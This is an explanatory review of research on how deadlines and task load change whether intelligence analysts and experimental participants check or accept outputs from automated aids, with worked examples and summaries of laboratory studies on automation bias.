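# How time pressure and workload affect analysts' reliance on machine outputs

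## What does it mean to rely on a machine output, and to check it?

Intelligence analysts turn raw material such as satellite photographs, intercepted messages and public posts into judgements that other people act on. Software now does much of the first sorting. It marks objects in images, matches faces or names across files, ranks reports, raises alerts, recommends a next step or writes a summary. Each of these results is a machine output, and the analyst must decide whether to accept it or check what it is based on. Checking takes time, so an analyst with a deadline or a long queue can save time by skipping it, and the finished product usually doesn't show that the check was skipped.

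Suppose software scans a satellite image of a depot, draws a box around a dark shape near the fence and labels it a vehicle. An analyst has to confirm or reject the label before a noon briefing. If she confirms it, the briefing will include the vehicle.

Verification, or checking, means looking at the underlying evidence, or at a second source, before accepting or rejecting the output. For the shape by the fence, she could at least open the image at full resolution and study the outline and the shadow, which might take half a minute. She could also compare images of the same spot from earlier weeks to see whether the shape ever moves, which might take perhaps five or ten minutes. A second source, such as a radar pass or a colleague who knows the site, might take an hour or might not arrive until the next day. These times are illustrative. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision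 Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) provides a rough laboratory comparison. Students ran a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. They took 21 to 29 seconds on average to act on a diagnosis, and they could open every relevant reading with a mouse click.

At half a minute each, a hundred boxes take fifty minutes to check. Comparing each box with older images, at five minutes apiece, takes more than eight hours. Checking capacity is the number of analyst hours available for this work in a given period.

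Acceptance is acting on a machine output or passing it on, whether or not anyone checked it. Reliance is letting the output determine the judgement, in whole or in part. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output when the person could have found the error. Reliance is not a fault in itself, since an analyst who relies on very accurate software may be using her time well. Some research uses the word more narrowly. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) uses "compliance" for following a recommendation or responding to an alarm, and "reliance" for leaving the system alone because it has raised no alarm.

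### Commission, omission and bias

Suppose the shape by the fence is a shipping container. If the analyst confirms it as a vehicle, she makes a commission error, which means she acts on a wrong machine output. Now suppose a real vehicle stands under netting at the other end of the depot and the software has drawn no box there. If she misses the vehicle for that reason, she makes an omission error. Doctors who prescribe with software can make both errors too. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which some participants acted on clinically incorrect alerts, and some failed to notice prescribing errors for which the software gave no alert.

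The same experience can affect the two errors differently, so a finding about one does not necessarily apply to the other. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people on a process-control simulation. Some experienced alarm failures during training, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms later made fewer omission errors, but they followed wrong diagnoses just as readily as the others. The study is small, but the result makes sense, because people who have seen an alarm miss a fault learn to distrust its silence but learn little about whether a diagnosis is right.

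Most of this vocabulary comes from cockpits and control rooms, where research on how people use automation began, not from intelligence analysis. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots did so, compared with a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist. Pilots and plant operators watch a running system while doing other things, whereas analysts usually judge separate items and can go back to them, so the findings do not automatically apply to analysts. The paper also cites a review by Lyell and Coiera that found similar errors in people with only one task, such as reading scans for cancer, which is closer to what analysts do.

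This research also gives the underlying tendency two names, complacency and automation bias. Complacency means watching an automated system too little to notice when it fails. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "automation bias" for both overlooking what a system fails to flag and acting on its incorrect advice. Researchers long studied complacency and automation bias separately, until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both and proposed one model to explain them in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

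Jovchevski and colleagues further divide automation bias into weak and strong forms. The bias is weak when a person follows the machine without consulting readily accessible contrary evidence, and strong when the person knows of the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. Both forms require that the evidence was within reach, so the researchers conclude that errors by someone with an unreasonable workload or no time to verify can fall outside the concept.

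That rule is sensible for assigning blame but awkward for studying the effects of deadlines. If the analyst has four seconds per box, her wrong confirmations may stop counting as bias just when they become most frequent. Overreliance has the same problem, because it also depends on what the person could have found. The container is in the briefing whichever label applies, so it seems safer to count the errors that get through first and argue about the label afterwards.

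### Time pressure, task load and workload

An analyst described as "under pressure" may be facing time pressure, a high task load or a high workload. Time pressure is having less time for a judgement than one would otherwise take; experimenters create it by cutting the seconds per image or setting a deadline. Task load is the amount of work imposed, such as the number of objects to classify or the number of tasks running at once. Workload is the effort a person feels the work demands. Researchers can't set workload directly, so they usually ask people about it afterwards, often with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six rating scales. Despite its name, the questionnaire measures workload, not task load as defined here.

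Felt workload can change while the task load stays the same. Manzey and colleagues gave all their groups the same set of faults in every block. Workload ratings on the NASA questionnaire fell in every group after the first block, including the group with no automated aid, because practice made the same load feel lighter. Assistance also made it feel lighter, and ratings fell most in the group whose aid did the most.

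Time pressure and task load, by contrast, are easy to change together by accident. Assigning forty boxes an hour instead of twenty doubles the load and halves the time for each box, so if acceptance rises, nobody can tell which change caused it. Manzey and colleagues point to a similar problem in earlier work by Lorenz and colleagues, which found that people with a highly automated aid spent more time cross-checking its diagnoses. That aid also gave its users a fixed interval to veto its action. The groups therefore worked under different time pressure, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the degree of automation.

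Felt workload is difficult to use as an explanation for how much analysts check, because checking itself takes effort and may raise the workload they report. A correlation between questionnaire scores and the amount of checking could therefore, on its own, wrongly suggest that a higher workload leads analysts to check more.

### Acceptance, inspection and errors caught

An observer could judge whether the analyst at the depot image has begun to check less by measuring how often she accepts the machine's label, how much of the evidence she opens before deciding, or how many of the machine's errors she catches. Studies often report one of these measures and discuss it as if it also showed the other two.

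An invented example shows how much they can differ. The software produces 100 boxes, of which 92 contain vehicles and 8 do not. The first two columns show the same analyst reviewing the boxes unhurried and then in a rush, and the third shows what would happen if she accepted every box.

| | Unhurried | Hurried | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images opened | 100 | 35 | 0 |
| Outputs accepted | 86 | 97 | 100 |
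| Correct outputs accepted (of 92) | 84 | 91 | 92 |
| Correct outputs wrongly rejected | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Machine errors caught (of 8) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Machine errors let through | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 90 | 93 | 92 |

When the analyst is hurried, she accepts more outputs, opens far fewer images, and is right more often. Her accuracy rises from 90 to 93 because she wrongly rejects only one real vehicle, compared with eight when she has more time. But she also catches only two errors instead of six, so the share of wrong outputs among those she passes on rises from about 2 per cent to about 6. Even accepting every output unchecked would be more accurate overall here than her unhurried work, because the software alone is right more often.

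In the hurried session, seven fewer real vehicles are wrongly rejected but four more false ones get through, so the session is worse only if a false vehicle in the briefing is more than 1.75 times as harmful as a missing one. An accuracy score counts the two mistakes equally, so it can't be used to answer a question about unchecked errors.

The acceptance rate is also ambiguous, because a person who agrees with correct software may have judged the image herself and reached the same answer. Kohn and colleagues note that some experimenters avoid this problem by asking for the person's own judgement before showing the machine's, then counting only the cases in which the two differed. This excludes cases where the person had already reached the machine's answer, but it measures whether people change their minds, and an analyst who starts with the machine's box on the screen has not yet formed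 a judgement to change.

Counting the evidence that people open measures checking better than most alternatives, but it can mislead. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the display hid each instrument reading until the participant clicked on it, so the log recorded which readings each person opened. The aid diagnosed several faults correctly and then got one wrong. The experimenters had warned everyone that this could happen and told them to check. While the aid was working properly, participants opened on average 93.5 per cent of the readings they needed to check it. Yet 18 of the 42 people with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 people without one identified the same fault correctly. Of those 18, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong.

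Participants who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace. In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked people what they had just looked at. Eleven had followed a wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary evidence. The other five had, but four of them could not report it correctly, including three who said that a nitrogen flow was at its standard level when it was much lower. The fifth knew that the evidence contradicted the diagnosis and followed the aid anyway. Strong bias, as Jovchevski and colleagues define it, thus accounts for one of the eleven cases, and the four who opened the evidence but could not report it correctly fit neither of their categories neatly. The numbers are tiny, and each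 of these error rates rests on one critical wrong diagnosis per person, but they are enough to show that opening the evidence and catching the error need to be counted separately.

People can check a machine output after they have accepted it. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) reviews research in which people kept verifying suggestions after accepting them. A late check may still catch the container by the fence, but perhaps not before noon.

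### Why asking about trust is a poor substitute

Questionnaires are easier to run than any of these methods, and much of the research uses them to ask people how much they trust the system. Trust is an expectation that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake, whereas reliance is behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) argues for measuring reliance separately, because a person can trust a system highly without having assessed its advice. The questionnaires also vary in quality. Kohn and colleagues found that the most common measure of trust in automation was a scale that a study's own researchers had made up, typically a single question about how much the participant trusted the system.

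Ratings of an AI system give some indication of whether people will follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' ratings and their tendency to follow the advice, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation in following unexplained. Participants who used the underlying evidence also tended to give lower ratings, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But the link between ratings and reliance can even reverse. In the interviews and think-aloud sessions behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI systems, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but they relied on them heavily.

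Trust and checking also change at different speeds. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, some participants saw the aid fail at the start of a long session. Their trust ratings dropped sharply, then gradually rose as the aid worked properly again. They continued to check more than people who had seen no failure, opening 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings against 92.0 per cent. Someone who looked only at the trust ratings would have expected this extra checking to fade.

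Researchers have therefore used verification as a behavioural measure of trust. Kohn and colleagues explain that double-checking a system signals distrust, particularly when checking carries a penalty, and some experimenters impose one deliberately, such as 30 seconds for each check. This inference is unreliable under pressure, because a busy person may follow a system for lack of mental resources rather than out of confidence. Kohn and colleagues also cite evidence that people with too little to do may check routinely. Decision time is a similarly weak measure under pressure. A quick decision ordinarily suggests trust, but a deadline makes people decide quickly whether or not they trust the system.

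Studies of how deadlines and workload affect checking can count the checks themselves, without inferring analysts' attitudes, provided the record captures those checks. But records have gaps. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that logs of conversations with AI systems contain what users type next but leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. Logs from imagery software have a similar gap. If an analyst phones a colleague about a shape by the fence, the analyst has checked it, but the log won't show the call.

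## Why would pressure make people check less?

An analyst with forty boxes left to review and an hour until noon may skip a check because she has better uses for the time. She may also distrust her own rushed judgment and let the software decide. Or she may open the image as usual and fail to notice that it contradicts the label. Any of these can lead to a shipping container being reported as a vehicle in the briefing, but the remedies differ. Extra staff would help an analyst who is short of time. A rule that she must open every image would not help an analyst who already opens them but misses the contradiction.

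### Checking has a price

Suppose the analyst will accept a label unless she checks it. A check is then worth making when

p × q × L > k × t

On the left side, p is the chance that the label is wrong, q is the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, and L is the loss from accepting a wrong label. Together they give the loss that a check prevents on average. On the right side, t is the number of minutes the check takes and k is the value of a minute spent on something else, so together they give the value of the other work that could be done in that time. Both sides need the same unit, such as minutes of ordinary work on a quiet day. L = 100 then means that a false vehicle in the briefing does as much harm as losing 100 of those minutes.

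Let p = 0.05, q = 0.8, L = 100 and t = 3. The benefit of a check is 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4. On a quiet day k is 1, so kt is 3 and the analyst should check. When more urgent items join the queue and k rises to 2, kt is 6 and she should accept the label unchecked. Her decision changes when k passes 1.33, even though the image, the software and her diligence have not changed. If a warning that the other side is setting out decoys then doubles p to 0.10, the benefit rises to 8 and she should check even at k = 2.

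A hurried analyst can also check less thoroughly. Suppose a half-minute look at the outline finds a quarter of the errors, for a benefit of 0.05 × 0.25 × 100 = 1.25. At k = 1 the full check is better, with a net gain of 1 against 0.75 for the quick look. At k = 2 the full check has a net loss of 2, while the quick look still gains 0.25. Pressure can therefore make analysts check less thoroughly before it makes them check less often, and a log that counts opened images would not show this change.

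The formula doesn't account for checks that persuade people to reject a correct label. If that happens with one correct label in fifty, and each wrongly rejected vehicle means a loss of 50, the average benefit falls by 0.95 × 0.02 × 50 = 0.95, to 3.05. The check is then barely worth doing even on the quiet day.

The analyst also has to guess p, which she can't reliably infer from the software's general accuracy. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, point out that the chance of an alarm being right depends on how common the real event is. Suppose software marks 95 per cent of vehicles and wrongly marks 5 per cent of other objects. At a depot where half the objects are vehicles, 5 per cent of the objects it marks are not vehicles. In a container yard where one object in ten is a vehicle, that figure is about 32 per cent.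 An analyst who checks as rarely in the yard as she did at the depot will check far too little.

Skipping checks may make analysts' estimates of p less accurate. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who solve a problem alone, verify an AI system's answer or use the answer unverified, then update their beliefs about the system from the outcome. They learn less from using an answer unverified than from verifying it, and what they learn is too optimistic. If real analysts learn this way, they could still underestimate p after a busy week of accepting outputs unchecked. But the simulation assumes this pattern, so it is not evidence that people learn this way.

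The same simulation replaces the sharp threshold with probabilities. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(θU), where U is the action's expected value and a higher θ means people choose the better option more consistently. With θ = 1, an analyst who can only check a label fully or accept it would check 73 per cent of labels on the quiet day, 12 per cent when k is 2, and 88 per cent after the decoy warning. This is more realistic than a sharp threshold, since nobody switches from always checking to never checking at k = 1.33.

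Some experiments support the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, though not necessarily consciously. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked online participants which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. When it gave its suggestion without an explanation, participants accepted more of its wrong answers on mazes of 25 by 25 squares than on those of 10 by 10. In a separate study with 114 people, larger payments for correct answers reduced overreliance.

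The maze-size result doesn't isolate the effect of checking effort. A bigger maze takes longer to check, but people are also worse at solving it, which gives them a reason to defer however much effort checking takes. The payment result avoids this problem, because money raises L without making the maze harder. The researchers also tried to make checking easier by highlighting the path behind each suggestion, so that a wrong answer showed up as a line through a wall. This reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, 50 by 50, but they found no reduction on the medium mazes, where they had also predicted one. They varied difficulty, explanations and pay, but not time, so applying these results to deadlines is an inference.

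The alarm study by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek fits the formula less well. In four experiments, 256 participants did a quality-control task with an imperfect alarm alongside other work. When they could not check the alarms and at least half were false, most participants left many unanswered. Letting them check greatly reduced this, even though each check took time from another task. The researchers expected people to check less when checking took more effort or when they had an additional task. The additional task affected the benefit of being able to check, but the effort of checking did not.

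In the formula k and t multiply, so doubling either should have the same effect. Perhaps the extra effort was too small to matter, or perhaps an additional task takes away something besides time, such as attention. The study also shows that the formula stops applying when an alarm is nearly always false. People ignore such an alarm, so a check no longer protects them from accepting it. The researchers therefore expected the most checking when half the alarms were right, and less at both extremes.

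### Haste weakens one's own judgement

Now suppose the analyst can consult only the image. She and the software each decide whether it contains a vehicle. The software is right 92 per cent of the time, and she is right 75 per cent of the time, or 65 per cent when she hurries. Their errors are independent. For 1,000 images, the disagreements work out as follows.

| | Unhurried (75%) | Hurried (65%) |
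|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 290 | 374 |
| Software right, analyst wrong | 230 | 322 |
| Analyst right, software wrong | 60 | 52 |
| Software right, as a share of disagreements | 79% | 86% |

The 230 comes from 0.92 × 0.25 and the 60 from 0.08 × 0.75. Haste makes her disagree with the software more often and makes the software more likely to be right when they disagree. Deferring to it therefore becomes more reasonable, even though it is no more accurate than before.

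But the software was already the better judge when she was unhurried, so if she only wants as many right answers as possible, she should follow it in every disagreement at both speeds. Time pressure changes her best choice only if she considers accepting a machine error worse than rejecting a correct answer. When she is unhurried and 75 per cent accurate, she should overrule the software if accepting an error is more than 3.8 times as harmful (230 ÷ 60). When she is rushed and 65 per cent accurate, it must be more than 6.2 times as harmful (322 ÷ 52). An analyst who puts the ratio at five should therefore start deferring when she is rushed.

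People don't always follow the best rule, however. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek describe probability matching, in which people who learn that 80 per cent of alarms are right respond to about 80 per cent of them. An analyst who did this when she disagreed with the software would follow it 79 per cent of the time when unhurried and 86 per cent when hurried. To make that change, she would have to notice that her own accuracy had dropped, which an overconfident analyst might not do.

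Whether such deference counts as overreliance depends on the definition. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) explains that reliance can be judged by outcome, where it is appropriate only if the accepted answer turns out to be right, or by strategy, where it is appropriate whenever the machine can be expected to do better than the person. By the strategy standard, our hurried analyst does nothing wrong by following the software every time. But she also lets all 80 of its errors through, which is a problem if her job is to catch them, even though overall accuracy is high.

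The assumption of independent errors is optimistic, because an odd shadow can fool both an analyst and a detector. Suppose she is still right 75 per cent of the time overall but misses half of the software's errors, instead of the quarter she would miss if their errors were independent. The two then disagree on 250 images, and the software is right on 210 of them, or 84 per cent, so deferring to it looks even better than before. But both are now wrong on 40 images instead of 20, so their agreement is less reassuring.

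Haste can also reduce q, the chance that a deliberate check succeeds. If q falls from 0.8 to 0.5 in the earlier example, the benefit of a check falls from 4 to 2.5, and the check is no longer worth making even at k = 1. Analysts under pressure could therefore check less because their checks are less likely to succeed, as well as because they have more competing demands on their time.

### Attention can fail during a check

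Some people do check and still miss what is on the screen. The clearest evidence comes from the life-support simulation run by Manzey and colleagues. Some students opened every reading they needed but still followed the wrong diagnosis, and in most of the cases probed, they could not correctly report what they had seen. Poor memory for the readings was not a general problem. Of the 77 students who caught the error in the second experiment, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

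The researchers also doubt that the students misunderstood the evidence, because they were well trained and the readings unequivocally contradicted the diagnosis. They compare the lapse to inattentional blindness, in which people look directly at something and don't perceive it. In the first experiment, reading times while the aid was still working properly didn't predict the lapse, since students who later missed its error spent as long on each reading as those who caught it.

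Yet the same students also saved effort in ways that fit the idea that people check less when checking takes more work. They opened 97.6 per cent of the necessary readings when two were enough to verify a diagnosis, and 93.1 per cent when they needed three or four. When verification also required them to intervene in the system, they completed 91.1 per cent of the steps. As the session went on, they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but kept opening the essential ones at a steady rate. This was a sensible way to save effort, and it did not reduce the accuracy of their diagnoses while the aid was right.

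The first experiment compared three degrees of automation. One aid only diagnosed the fault, another also listed the repairs, and the most automated one carried out the repairs once the student confirmed its diagnosis. Students with the most automated aid spent less time on verification than those with the diagnosis alone. On the hardest faults they also completed fewer steps than either other group, mostly because they skipped the interventions. Yet they did not make noticeably more errors when the aid failed. Five of the 14 did not catch the wrong diagnosis, compared with six of 14 with the diagnosis alone and seven of 14 with the list of repairs, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference.

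The second experiment tested the effect of experience. The researchers expected a long run of correct diagnoses to make people careless, because skipping checks during the run would have no bad consequences. The length of the run had no measurable effect. Six of 44 students followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and five of 44 did so after twenty. Seeing the aid fail once at the start of the session had a much larger effect. Two of the 44 students who saw this failure later followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who did not see it. An early failure could raise a student's estimate of p or keep her alert while she reads, and the error counts fit either explanation.

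Neither experiment varied time pressure or task load. As side jobs, every student had to record a carbon dioxide value each minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute. The results show that people can look at evidence without registering it, but not that pressure makes them do so more often.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, treats complacency and most forms of automation bias as failures of attention. It concludes that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. This account most directly predicts that extra tasks will cause missed errors. Its prediction is less clear for an analyst who has four seconds for one image and nothing else to do, because no other task is competing for her attention. A very short look could still prevent her from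 noticing a mismatch, since the students who caught the wrong diagnosis were the ones who slowed down when the readings did not fit.

### What would separate the explanations?

If checking no longer seems worth the time and effort, hurried people should make fewer or shallower checks. They should also return to fuller checks when someone raises the stakes, warns them of decoys or gives them a quicker way to check, even if the deadline stays the same.

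An experimenter can isolate the effect of weaker judgement by removing the opportunity to check. In a face-matching task, for example, participants can compare two faces on a screen, give an answer, see the machine's answer and then choose whether to change their own. They have no further information to open, so the time or effort of checking can't explain a difference in how often they switch. If hurried participants still switch to the machine's answer more often than unhurried ones, it is probably because they trust their own answers less.

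The experimenter should count switches per disagreement, not per image. In the table above, an analyst who followed the software in 79 per cent of disagreements at both speeds would switch on 230 of 1,000 images when unhurried and on about 297 when hurried. The increase would occur because she disagreed with the software more often, while her willingness to defer stayed the same.

Failures of attention leave errors in outputs that people have checked, so they should be measured by the share of errors people catch in the outputs they open. The invented analyst opened all 100 images when unhurried and caught six of the eight errors. In a rush, she opened 35 and caught two. If she chose those 35 at random, they would contain 2.8 errors on average, and at her unhurried rate of three quarters she would catch 2.1 of them. The drop in the number of checks is therefore enough to explain her result.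 If she had opened all 100 in the rush and still caught only two, the problem would lie in how she looked at them.

Even then, she might have chosen to glance at each image because a proper look took too much time or effort. The students in the life-support simulation could have made a similar choice, since they were told to check the readings and could comply by just clicking through them. Paying people more for each error they catch would help distinguish a choice to glance from a lapse in attention, although the money may also sharpen attention. Asking people what they saw would help too, because someone who chose to glance should know it, whereas the students who misreported the nitrogen flow apparently believed they had read it.

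## What happens when each image gets less time?

Several research groups have tested people on tasks that resemble the work of the analyst at the depot. Participants search a picture for a target, or decide whether two photographs show the same person, while software offers its own answer. The researchers vary how many seconds participants get for each picture. The studies that describe their participants used students, novices or members of the public, who resemble analysts less closely than the tasks resemble intelligence work.

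People who do these tasks without software make more mistakes when they hurry. *Time pressure and reward value’s influence on visual search performance and behavior* reviews experiments with luggage X-rays, letters and abstract shapes, in all of which people under time pressure traded accuracy for speed. Shorter viewing times don't affect software that has already produced its answer, so its advantage over the person grows. Some experiments with software measured how often people followed it, while others measured how much of the picture they looked at or how many of the software's errors they missed.

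### Hurried people follow an accurate aid more often

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked people to detect targets in simulated drone experiments with the help of diagnostic software. They varied the software's reliability and the time people had to evaluate its recommendations. People under time pressure were more likely to depend on the software, which improved the joint performance of person and software when the software was highly reliable and worsened it when the software was unreliable.

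The drop in performance with the unreliable software suggests that hurried people accepted more of its errors. It doesn't prove this, because haste also weakens people's own judgement, and a joint performance score can't separate the two effects.

Rice and Keller published a separate article on the same question that year. Tunstall and Rice (2013) summarise it in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*. By their account, people who had enough time and a highly reliable aid tended to ignore its advice and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure tended to comply, and equalled or exceeded the aid's own performance. Anyone who exceeded the aid must have corrected some of its errors, so at least some hurried participants did more than copy its answers.

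People who learn to follow an aid under time pressure can keep following it after the pressure is gone. Rice, Keller and two colleagues tested this in *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010). In two sessions, 72 students did a simulated target-detection task with an aid that was right 95 per cent of the time. Some were under time pressure in both sessions, some in neither, and some in only the first or only the second. Students who had been hurried in the first session did just as well in the second whether or not they were still hurried. They had learned that complying with the aid worked well, and they kept complying when they had time to overrule it.

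That was a useful lesson because the aid was so accurate. But an analyst who spends a crisis week accepting boxes from good software might keep the habit in the next, quieter week, when she has time to check them. If the software has meanwhile started to fail on a new kind of target, the habit is no longer useful, and having more time won't necessarily break it.

Tunstall and Rice varied both time pressure and search difficulty, and found that time pressure helped less when targets were easy to find. This makes sense if the benefit comes from people deferring to software that is more accurate than they are, because someone who can spot a target quickly has little to gain from the software's output, even in a hurry.

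A time limit may also put people under little pressure. Liu, Ghatas and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of System Reliability and Time Pressure*, gave 24 students a task much like the depot example. Software drew red boxes around the vehicles it classified as targets in images from a simulated drone, and the students had 5 or 10 seconds to correct, accept or reject the boxes. The software was right either 40 or 80 per cent of the time, and the students did not know which. They also had three side tasks. On average they took 2.4 to 2.8 seconds per image, well under even the shorter limit.

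Liu and colleagues report that students were significantly more accurate with the 5-second limit, at about 85 per cent against 82, and that the limit had no significant effect on how long they took. But two labels in their statistical tables appear to be swapped. In the tables for accuracy and processing time, the effect size listed for "system reliability" matches the one recomputed for time pressure from the published averages, and vice versa. If the labels are switched back, the shorter limit made students about 0.3 seconds faster and did not significantly change their accuracy, which is a less surprising result.

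If a student did nothing before the time ran out, the system accepted the machine's boxes as they stood. An acceptance in the logs may therefore not mean that the student decided to accept the boxes. The researchers suspect that the shorter limit caused some of these automatic acceptances.

### Hurried people look at less, with or without an aid

Airport screening also resembles imagery analysis, since screeners look for a few dangerous shapes among many harmless ones. Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each luggage X-ray. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and others had one with low reliability. The aid gave its advice before people inspected the bag in the first experiment, and between their inspection and final answer in the second.

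In an experiment where the advice came first, cutting the time made people perform worse whether or not they had an aid. In a separate experiment where the advice came after people's first answer, only those without an aid got worse. This may be because people who already have the advice must use the same 4.5 seconds to search the bag and decide whether they believe the advice, while people who get it later can use it to replace an answer they are unsure of. Because the comparison is between separate experiments, the timing of the advice may not be the only cause.

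These results give less support for working quickly than those of Rice and Keller. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. An analyst whose software draws boxes on an image before she opens it is in the same position as the people in the first experiment, where the aid did not prevent the effects of time pressure.

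Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, recorded how much of each image people examined. The X-ray appeared in full for a fifth of a second and then turned grey. Participants used the mouse to move a small window that uncovered about 6 per cent of the image at a time. Forty-five novices searched 240 bags for a gun or a knife, and half contained one. One group had 5 seconds per bag and the other had 10.

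For half the bags, each participant also had an aid. It gave its verdict before the bag appeared, and a green or red frame then stayed around the image during the search. The aid was right 85 per cent of the time, but its green verdicts were more reliable than its red ones. In every 60 bags it raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon, so a red frame was wrong in 8 of 37 cases (22 per cent) and a green frame in 1 of 23 (4 per cent). The researchers warned participants that the aid could make both kinds of error.

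Participants with 5 seconds were right on 83.7 per cent of bags, compared with 90.4 per cent for those with 10. On bags without a weapon, the 5-second group stopped searching sooner and uncovered less of the image, and their accuracy was 4.0 percentage points lower. On bags with a weapon, they uncovered about as much as the 10-second group but moved across the image faster, and their accuracy was 9.4 points lower. A record of the area uncovered would therefore have shown little difference between the groups on the bags where their accuracy differed most.

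Rieger and colleagues compare this with an earlier eye-tracking study by McCarley, which also used luggage X-rays. When he told people to favour speed over accuracy, they inspected less of the image and made fewer and shorter fixations, the pauses in which the eye takes in detail. An analyst in a hurry may likewise look over the whole depot but give each part too little time.

The aid also made people stop sooner on bags without a weapon, which was fairly safe because a green frame was rarely wrong. If hurried people rely on software to save time, the aid should have reduced their searching more than it did for people with 10 seconds. Rieger and colleagues found no sign of this in how much people searched or how accurate they were. Hurried participants based some answers on less evidence, but the study found no evidence that they relied more on the aid. With 45 people divided between the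 two time limits, the study could have missed a modest effect.

The aid led people into errors. The published averages imply that participants wrongly reported a weapon in about 17 per cent of harmless bags with the aid and about 13 per cent without it. The aid raised a false alarm on more than a quarter of the harmless bags, so people must have rejected many of its errors and accepted others. The researchers found no significant difference between the two time limits in how much the aid increased false reports.

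They suggest several reasons why their result differs from Rice and Keller's. The earlier experiments used much harsher time limits, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. The luggage task was also fairly easy, and people were slightly more accurate without the aid (88.3 per cent) than with it (86.3 per cent). People who can do the job better than the software have good reason not to follow it more. This explains the unhurried group better than the hurried one, which was slightly less accurate than the aid (83.7 per cent against 85), though the hurried group could have gained little by copying it.

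The researchers excluded three of the 48 participants, all from the 5-second group, because in the second half of the experiment they either never responded or answered without uncovering any of the image. This is reasonable in a study of how people search. But someone who answers without uncovering anything has stopped checking, so the exclusions may make the effect of time pressure on checking look smaller than it was.

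The results of Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* are easier to interpret. Participants looked for target letters in simulated medical images, either alone or with a highly reliable aid, and again uncovered the image with a mouse. Time pressure changed from image to image in one experiment and between blocks of images in the other, but the results were the same. When they had to hurry, people without the aid became worse at telling images with a target from images without one, while people with the aid did not. People also searched less under time pressure, and less with the aid.

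Rieger and Manzey take the reduced search as a sign that participants followed the aid without thoroughly checking its recommendations. That is probably right, but participants can't have followed the aid every time, because they would then have performed exactly as well as it did. At both levels of pressure, people with the aid did worse than it would have done alone, so they must sometimes have overruled it when it was right. Their shorter searches seem to have left them with enough evidence to disagree with the aid, but not enough to judge reliably when it was wrong.

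### Did hurried people accept more of the machine's errors?

In the luggage and medical experiments, people saw less because they chose to spend less time looking. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, controlled the viewing time. They asked 129 people in the United States, recruited online, to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. Each participant saw 78 pairs, and the faces disappeared after 2 seconds for a third of the pairs, 5 seconds for another third and 10 seconds for the rest.

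The participant first gave her own answer and said whether it was a guess, probable or definite. She then saw a simulated face-recognition system's answer beside her own and gave a final answer. She could take as long as she liked over both answers but could not see the faces again. The researchers told everyone truthfully that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

To create the system's mistakes, Hua and colleagues started with a real face-recognition network that had classified all 78 pairs correctly. They reversed its answer on six pairs that were difficult for it. Each viewing time had two of these pairs, one showing the same person and one showing two different people.

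The table gives the main results. The accuracy of the first answers follows from the published averages.

| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Final answers right | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Gain after the system's answer, in percentage points | 14.8 | 13.8 | 12.2 |
| Answers switched | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |
| Relative fall in accuracy on pairs the system got wrong | 44.4% | 45.3% | 31.1% |

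Participants switched their answer significantly more often after 2 or 5 seconds than after 10, and nearly all the switches were towards the system's answer. The difference between 2 and 5 seconds was not significant. Earlier research that Hua and colleagues cite found that people usually take 5 to 6 seconds over such a pair when nobody hurries them. The 10-second limit was therefore generous, and even the fairly mild 5-second limit increased switching.

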